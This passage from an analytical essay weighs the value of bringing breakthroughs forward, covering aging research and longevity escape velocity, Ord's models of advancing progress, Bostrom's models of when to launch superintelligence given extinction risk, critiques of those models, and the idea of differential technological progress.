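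Ascani argues that longer lives would not replace births. Families have fewer children as they become richer, so a lack of resources doesn't limit births, and people who stayed young for longer might have more children. Aging research could then be worth even more on the impersonal view, because it would also add those children's lives. But as Ascani accepts, an impersonal view raises the value of preventing human extinction by far more, so aging research may rank lower among a funder's options.

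He thinks current population trends are the right guide because escape velocity, if it happens, will probably come in this century or the next. But the people it saves would live long after that. With a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death, they would live less than a tenth of their 1,000 expected years in the first century. If the world later reached a fixed maximum population, each survivor would take a place that a newborn could have had. If that happened after 100 years, the gain per person saved, on an impersonal view, would fall from 1,000 QALYs to about 95.

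### Why the arrival date still matters

How much time extra research saves depends on how far away the breakthrough is. If the field grows by 5% a year, an extra year's worth of today's research saves about 7.5 months on a breakthrough 10 years away, worth 23 billion QALYs on Ascani's figures, but only one month on a breakthrough 50 years away, worth 3 billion. When Ascani advises ignoring the debate about when escape velocity will arrive, he assumes that the time saved is already known.

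A more distant breakthrough is also more likely to be made unnecessary by another technology before it arrives. Suppose a project would make a therapy arrive a year sooner, and there is a 3% chance each year that something else makes the therapy unnecessary. The chance that the therapy will still be needed is 55% if it is 20 years away and 30% if it is 40 years away, so the expected advance falls from about 6.6 months to 3.6 months.

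Artificial intelligence is the obvious candidate. Ascani expected biologists to reach escape velocity before AI automated research, but some heads of AI companies now expect much faster progress. Their companies would benefit if people believed them. Steele quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as predicting that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts protein structures, thinks the end of disease may be possible within a decade or so.

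If Amodei is right, ordinary research done today may save very little time. A field that works ten times as fast would do what now takes a year in about five weeks. A project would save more if it started something that faster research can't shorten, such as a long trial in humans.

### Is escape velocity plausible?

The futurist Ray Kurzweil claims that research already adds four months to people's remaining life expectancy for every year they live, and that it will add a full year by 2029. *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, a Ukrainian news article from 24tv.ua, compares this claim with US life tables. A 60-year-old man can expect to live another 21.79 years and a 61-year-old another 21.04, so medicine would have to add about 0.75 years to the 60-year-old's life expectancy during that year to keep his remaining time from shrinking.

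S. Jay Olshansky, an expert on aging and mortality at the University of Illinois Chicago, calls escape velocity "voodoo demography". In a 2024 study, he and his colleagues found that gains in life expectancy had mostly slowed between 1990 and 2019 in some of the world's longest-lived populations. Each added year of life expectancy required a larger fall in death rates than the last. They thought radical life extension was unlikely this century unless scientists could slow aging.

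Patricio and Baudisch dispute the slowdown. Japan's life expectancy rose by about 0.37 years per year while it was catching up with the leading countries, then by about 0.18 once it led. They argue that Japan's gains slowed because it had caught up, and that the leading countries' average pace has not changed. In their model, the probability that this pace has changed at all since 1836 is about 7%. The probability of a change in the last ten years is less than 1%, but a modest slowdown could easily go undetected over so few years.

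This dispute hardly matters for escape velocity, because people would still age and die even if life expectancy kept rising at its historical pace. Life expectancy in Olshansky's longest-lived populations rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, or about 0.22 years per year. That is around a fifth of the full year per year that escape velocity requires.

Past gains also came largely from helping more people reach old age. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025), in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, estimate that in industrialized countries with good records, the death rates of different populations converge at age 95 to 100. That age is about the same as it was more than thirty years ago, although mortality at younger ages has fallen greatly. The biologist Venki Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Will we ever achieve immortality?*, thinks people are unlikely to live much past 120 without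 a change in the biology of aging.

Optimists can point to failed predictions of a limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* reports that many people in the 1960s thought medicine had exhausted the possible gains, just before large advances against heart disease. It also reports that life expectancy is still rising in parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. These are good reasons to doubt a fixed ceiling, but even the advances against heart disease didn't bring escape velocity.

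A faster pace would probably need treatments that reverse aging in many tissues, and these are at an early stage. In April 2026, a doctor in California injected ER-100, which is meant to reprogram old cells to behave like younger ones, into the eye of a man with glaucoma, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). The injection was part of a trial for one disease in one organ. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a specialist in cancer cells, expresses doubt that such reprogramming can let people live as long as they like, because it would be very hard to stop the body from aging without serious side effects.

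Even a successful therapy might take decades to prove. Olshansky notes that if a treatment promises 20 more years of life, researchers must show that people who receive it live 20 years longer than similar people who don't. Many older people would die before the results came in, so they would have to decide whether to take the treatment without knowing if it worked. Starting the trial a year sooner would bring the answer a year sooner for everyone after them.

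## Can bringing a breakthrough forward be worthless or harmful?

The calculations so far assume that nobody is worse off when a breakthrough arrives sooner. That assumption fails if the breakthrough is dangerous or if it also brings a later disaster forward. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the value of faster progress can depend heavily on whether it brings such a disaster forward.

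### Moving all of progress a year earlier

Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts science, technology, the economy and moral norms permanently a year ahead of where they would have been. This shifts the whole curve of quality of life over time one year to the left. Because quality of life has tended to rise, people are better off in most years.

Humanity won't last forever, so the gain can't be permanent, and its size depends on what happens at the end. Suppose quality of life rises steadily from 1 unit a year now to 10 units a year in 1,000 years, when humanity ends. If a one-year advance doesn't change that end date, humanity skips a year worth 1 unit now and gets an extra year worth 10 units at the end, for a net gain of 9.

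If the end also comes a year sooner, the area loses the slice on the left and gains nothing on the right, so the advance reduces total value by 1 unit. People gain 9 units in total by reaching each stage of progress a year sooner, but nobody is alive in what would have been the last year, which was worth 10.

Ord finds it plausible that faster progress would leave the date of humanity's end unchanged, as it would if the cause were an asteroid or the death of the sun. He also finds it plausible that faster progress would bring the end closer, since a nuclear war or the exhaustion of a civilization's resources would probably come sooner if everything else did. He argues that the historical evidence for the benefits of progress can't settle whether speeding it up is good overall, because that evidence doesn't show whether progress also brings the end closer. He doesn't claim that progress is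 bad, and he takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely.

Advancing progress can still be worthwhile on average when we don't know whether it would also bring humanity's end forward. Ord notes that if the final years will be ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that the end date stays the same is enough. If they will be only twice as good, the chance has to be 50%.

These figures are for a single advance of one year. A lasting speed-up, in which all progress happens 1% faster from now on, puts the world one year ahead after a century and ten years ahead after a thousand years. Ord points out that if humanity's end also comes sooner, humanity goes through the same stages with less time to enjoy each one. The table gives the results for the same example, in units of one year at today's quality of life.

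| | End keeps its date | End moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Everything one year sooner | +9 | −1 |
| Everything 1% faster from now on | +45 | −54 |

To do more good than harm in expectation, the lasting speed-up needs a 55% chance that the end date stays the same, compared with 10% for the one-year advance. The threshold is higher because the speed-up can shorten every later stage by 1%, including the best ones, while the advance can only lose a year at today's low quality.

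Discounting can hide the problem. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life lost 300 years from now counts about 1/8,000 as much as one lost today, so an earlier end barely affects the total. Ord finds this troubling, because the case for progress would then depend on caring very little about the people it harms.

His argument is about everything happening earlier together, so it applies to a single breakthrough only to the extent that the breakthrough changes when humanity ends. A better treatment for arthritis probably has almost no effect on that date, but a cheap way to make dangerous viruses might have a large effect.

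### If quality of life levels off

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has another reason to doubt that faster progress does much for the distant future. He expects physical limits to stop progress long before humanity ends. Growth of 1% a year, for example, would multiply the economy by more than 10^43 in 10,000 years. Once quality of life has reached its ceiling, people will live equally well whether their ancestors reached it early or late. If the world of 1900 had appeared in 1800, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but the same events would have followed, a hundred years sooner.

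A ceiling on quality of life limits the gain from an advance but doesn't remove it, as Ord's case with a fixed end date shows. Suppose quality of life reaches 10 units and then stays there until the end. A one-year advance is worth 9 units, all of which go to people who live before the ceiling is reached. The gain stays at 9 units even if the good years last for a billion years, in which case it is less than a billionth of the total.

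Christiano accepts that progress matters enormously for people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. But he thinks the prospects of people who live after that depend mainly on dangers that people create, and faster progress brings both these dangers and the means of handling them sooner.

One reader objected that faster progress wouldn't change when asteroids and other natural disasters strike, so society would be better prepared for them. Christiano replied that such threats are very rare. Ord cites fossil evidence that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 0.001% a year. Having full protection a year sooner would therefore raise humanity's chance of survival by at most 0.001 percentage points. Whether that is negligible depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. If it would survive a billion years, the expected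 gain is up to 10,000 years.

### How long a delay is safety worth?

This kind of calculation leads to the conclusion of *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom. The waste is all the good lives that people could have lived if advanced technology had come sooner, so delay is a great loss on a view that counts every possible future life. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarizes the earlier paper as showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they lower the risk of extinction.

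A small reduction in extinction risk can outweigh a long delay because the future could be very long. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of a thousand years would lose a millionth of the future's value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would make up for that loss, and lowering it by a percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

These numbers hold only if humanity is almost perfectly safe afterwards. If humanity still faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, it could expect to survive only about 1,000 more years, and a one-percentage-point increase in its chance of survival now would be worth a delay of about ten years. The case for very long delays therefore needs both a small reduction in risk now and some reason to think that later risks will be extremely low.

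### The break-even condition

The same comparison works for any breakthrough that might cause a catastrophe. Making it arrive a year sooner is worthwhile only if:

Benefit of having it for the extra year > added risk of catastrophe × what the catastrophe would destroy

The added risk is the risk if the breakthrough comes now minus the risk if it comes a year later. Even a very dangerous technology can pass this test if another year of preparation would make it no safer.

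Counting only people now alive, we can roughly estimate how much added risk of catastrophe would cancel the benefit of getting a technology a year sooner. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, in a world of roughly 8 billion people. Suppose the technology would stop all these deaths at once, a catastrophe would kill everyone, and each survivor would gain the same number of years. Getting the technology a year sooner would then save 62 million people, while a catastrophe would kill 8 billion. The benefit would be cancelled if the added risk were 62 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.8 percentage points.

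The length of the new lives cancels out because it appears on both sides. But the other assumptions favor the technology. If it could prevent only half of all deaths, the limit would be 0.4 percentage points. If it prevented all of them but gave each person only 20 more years, while a catastrophe took 60 years from everyone, the limit would be 0.26 points.

Counting future generations changes the answer far more. With a billion good years at stake, one year of benefit justifies an added risk of at most one in a billion. Two people who agree on every fact about the technology could therefore disagree by a factor of several million about how much risk to accept for an earlier date.

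Waiting can also be dangerous. If the world faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year until the breakthrough ends that risk, getting the breakthrough a year sooner avoids a year of exposure. This raises the acceptable added risk from about 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points for people now alive, and from one in a billion to about one in a thousand for someone who counts all future lives. Ord distinguishes this danger, which builds up the longer people stay in a risky situation, from the danger of a single step such as switching on a new technology. Taking the step sooner shortens the exposure but leaves less time to make it safe.

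*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies this distinction to a laboratory that could pause its development of AI. During a pause, researchers learn how to make later development safer, but the laboratory still faces danger from its existing systems. A month's pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk it adds. The simplest version of this comparison assumes that the laboratory follows the same path after the pause as it would have without one. That assumption fails if computing power keeps growing, because the laboratory would resume with more of it.

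### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper works out the best date for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Unlike *Astronomical Waste*, it counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence works as hoped, its medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years comes to 42 years on average.

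That threshold depends heavily on how long the new lives last. It falls to 33% if a successful launch adds only 20 years, and to 44% if the launch adds 1,400 years but the discount rate is 3%.

Another option, besides launching now or never launching, is to wait until the technology is safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while 2.5% of people die each year until the launch. The table shows the delay, calculated with his formula, that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy.

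| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

This table gives 31 years where Bostrom's gives 14.3. Bostrom's figure is a mistake, which a commenter spotted in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong.

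If the launch initially has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the best delay is longest when research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year. The best delay is shorter if research is slower, because waiting reduces the risk very little, and also if it is faster, because the risk soon becomes small. The launch can still be dangerous when the best delay is short. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk a year, the best date is about nine years away, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32%.

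The break-even condition explains these results. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, the model recommends launching once the risk has fallen to 18.6%. At that point, waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and 81% of them, or about 2% of the population, would otherwise have lived to enjoy a successful launch.

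However, the death rate of 2.5% overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom chose it because, if constant, it gives people an average of 40 more years. Real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age, so most of the deaths come later. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a current rate of only about 0.8%. If the rate stays between 0.8% and 1% during the wait, the initial risk is 20%, and research cuts that risk by 10% a year, the best delay is 9 to 11 years instead of 8 months.

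Other changes matter less. Discounting at 3% lengthens the 8-month delay to about 2.6 years, because the centuries after a successful launch then count for less. If life after the launch would be far better than life today, discounting can instead shorten the delay, because it makes people impatient to begin that life. Assuming people are averse to gambling with their lifespan lengthens the delay, but doesn't change the general pattern in Bostrom's calculations.

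### Moving quickly, then pausing

Safety research won't remove the same share of the risk every year. Bostrom expects moderate progress until the first system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can't yet test the system they are worried about. Once they have it, they can study it directly and use it in their research. He assumes progress will be very rapid for some weeks or months, then fast for about a year, and much slower after several more years.

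In Bostrom's model, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years after building the system but before releasing it widely. In many of his scenarios, it is also best to build the system sooner, so that the period of rapid safety research starts earlier.

He also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Researchers test it each time they have lowered the risk by another 20%, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. But these tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes each one 80% of the time.

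The advice to move quickly depends on the pause happening. If competition leads developers to release the system as soon as they have it, building it sooner only leaves less time for safety research. Bostrom admits that nobody has full control over the timing. The leading companies are now at most months apart, so none of them could pause for long without falling behind.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, so people see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work might move to secret or military projects. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so AI advances dangerously fast once it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He prefers a pause by a single leading developer, because it ends when a competitor catches up. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

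### Who counts, and who decides?

Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers only people now alive. He worries that policymakers will treat Bostrom's results as advice, and that Bostrom can always answer that he was only exploring one moral view. Several LessWrong commenters made the same complaint. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider that moral view correct on its own, but that it may be part of a better one and so is worth studying separately.

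This defense of the calculation is reasonable, but the omission greatly affects the result. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, the initial risk is 20%, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is 29 years if the annual risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, but about 8 years if it is 1%.

People can favor a longer delay while still giving weight to their own interests. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the case where the model originally gave an 8-month delay, they would wait 11 years. This would lower their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

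Bostrom argues that governments act more as if they cared about their existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on services for the current population than on preventing climate change, for example. A commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. The commenter seems right on this point, since someone can give each future person very little weight and still regard extinction as much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

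Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live but largely ignores what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in exchange for living to 1,000. If they cared only about their own lives, refusing would mean they considered the longer life hardly any better than the one they expect. More likely, they also care about what happens to their children and to humanity, or doubt that the offer is real. Haggstrom has no survey to support his guess, and Bostrom has no evidence that people would accept the gamble.

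Bostrom discusses concern for relatives, but only for those who already exist. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel. Replying to a LessWrong comment by Jan Kulveit, he agreed that people may also want the world not to end, and said that this belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimize extinction risk.

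Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent to the risk. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. Kulveit objected that the analysis leaves the patient out of the decision about the surgery. Bostrom answered that one can work out the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it, and that the people who decide will probably not be those with the best right to do so. His answer explains why the paper leaves out consent, but it doesn't give anyone the right to take the risk on behalf of everyone else.

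The benefits might also reach very few people. Bostrom's models give the longer life to everyone, but one commenter imagined that only about 3,000 billionaires would receive it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and practically no risk would be worth taking. The 97% threshold in the simplest model would fall to 25% if 1% of people received the longer life, and to 77% if 10% did. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick and poor should usually prefer an earlier launch, but he sets aside the question of who would get the benefits. A poor person who would face the full risk but couldn't afford the treatment would have much less reason to want an earlier launch.

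Another commenter objected to Bostrom's argument by citing one of his footnotes, which says the risk can mean the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. The simplest model would then assign the same value to a 97% chance of killing everyone and the certainty of killing 97% of people, if survivors lived for 1,400 years in both cases. The commenter argued that most people would find the certain killings monstrous, but that the gamble is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

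Bostrom replied that the simplest model can only tell us whether life expectancy rises, not whether the risk is acceptable. This limits what the 97% figure can prove. He also saw a moral difference between going out to kill people and allowing a technology to develop. That distinction is harder to apply to the people who build the system, since they would be causing the danger themselves.

### Why the order of arrival can matter more than the date

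Ord's and Christiano's arguments both suggest paying more attention to which technologies come first. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 20 and a safeguard against it in year 25, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year in between.

| What changes | Years without the safeguard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4.9% |
| Both arrive one year sooner | 5 | 4.9% |
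| Only the safeguard arrives one year sooner | 4 | 3.9% |
| Only the dangerous technology arrives one year sooner | 6 | 5.9% |
| Both arrive ten years later | 5 | 4.9% |

Moving both dates by the same amount, even by ten years, doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe, but moving only one of them by a year changes it by about a percentage point. An evaluator who looked only at the safeguard's arrival date would treat the second and third rows as equally good.

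Ord uses the term "differential progress" for attempts to advance some kinds of progress relative to others. He warns of the uncomfortable consequence that if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, advancing the rest must be worse than advancing everything. This could be a reason to delay some science and technology while trying to speed up moral and institutional progress.

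This goal is hard to fund because research rarely affects only one technology. In the example, a laboratory tool that made the safeguard arrive one year sooner and the dangerous technology two years sooner would lengthen the gap between them from five years to six. Its developers could still truthfully say that they had sped up work on safety. Christiano guesses that progress in the social sciences usually helps on balance and that progress in the hard sciences usually hurts, but such broad categories are a poor guide to individual projects, since biology can produce both a malaria vaccine and a deadly engineered virus.

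The order in which two technologies arrive can also matter when neither is a safeguard against the other. Bostrom points out that if an effective treatment for aging came before superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer for AI to become safe. Suppose everyone knew that such a treatment would cut death rates by 90% in five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait to launch superintelligence as would die in nine and a half years at today's death rates. Some LessWrong commenters thought he should have estimated how likely this is, since he considers many rates of safety progress in detail but treats a medical breakthrough as a side case. Bostrom answered that progress against aging has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

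The value of speeding up aging research depends partly on whether a treatment arrives before superintelligence. With a treatment available a year before, fewer people would die of aging during each further year spent on safety, so it would be easier to justify delaying the launch. A treatment that arrived a year after the launch would be too late to affect the decision about when to launch.
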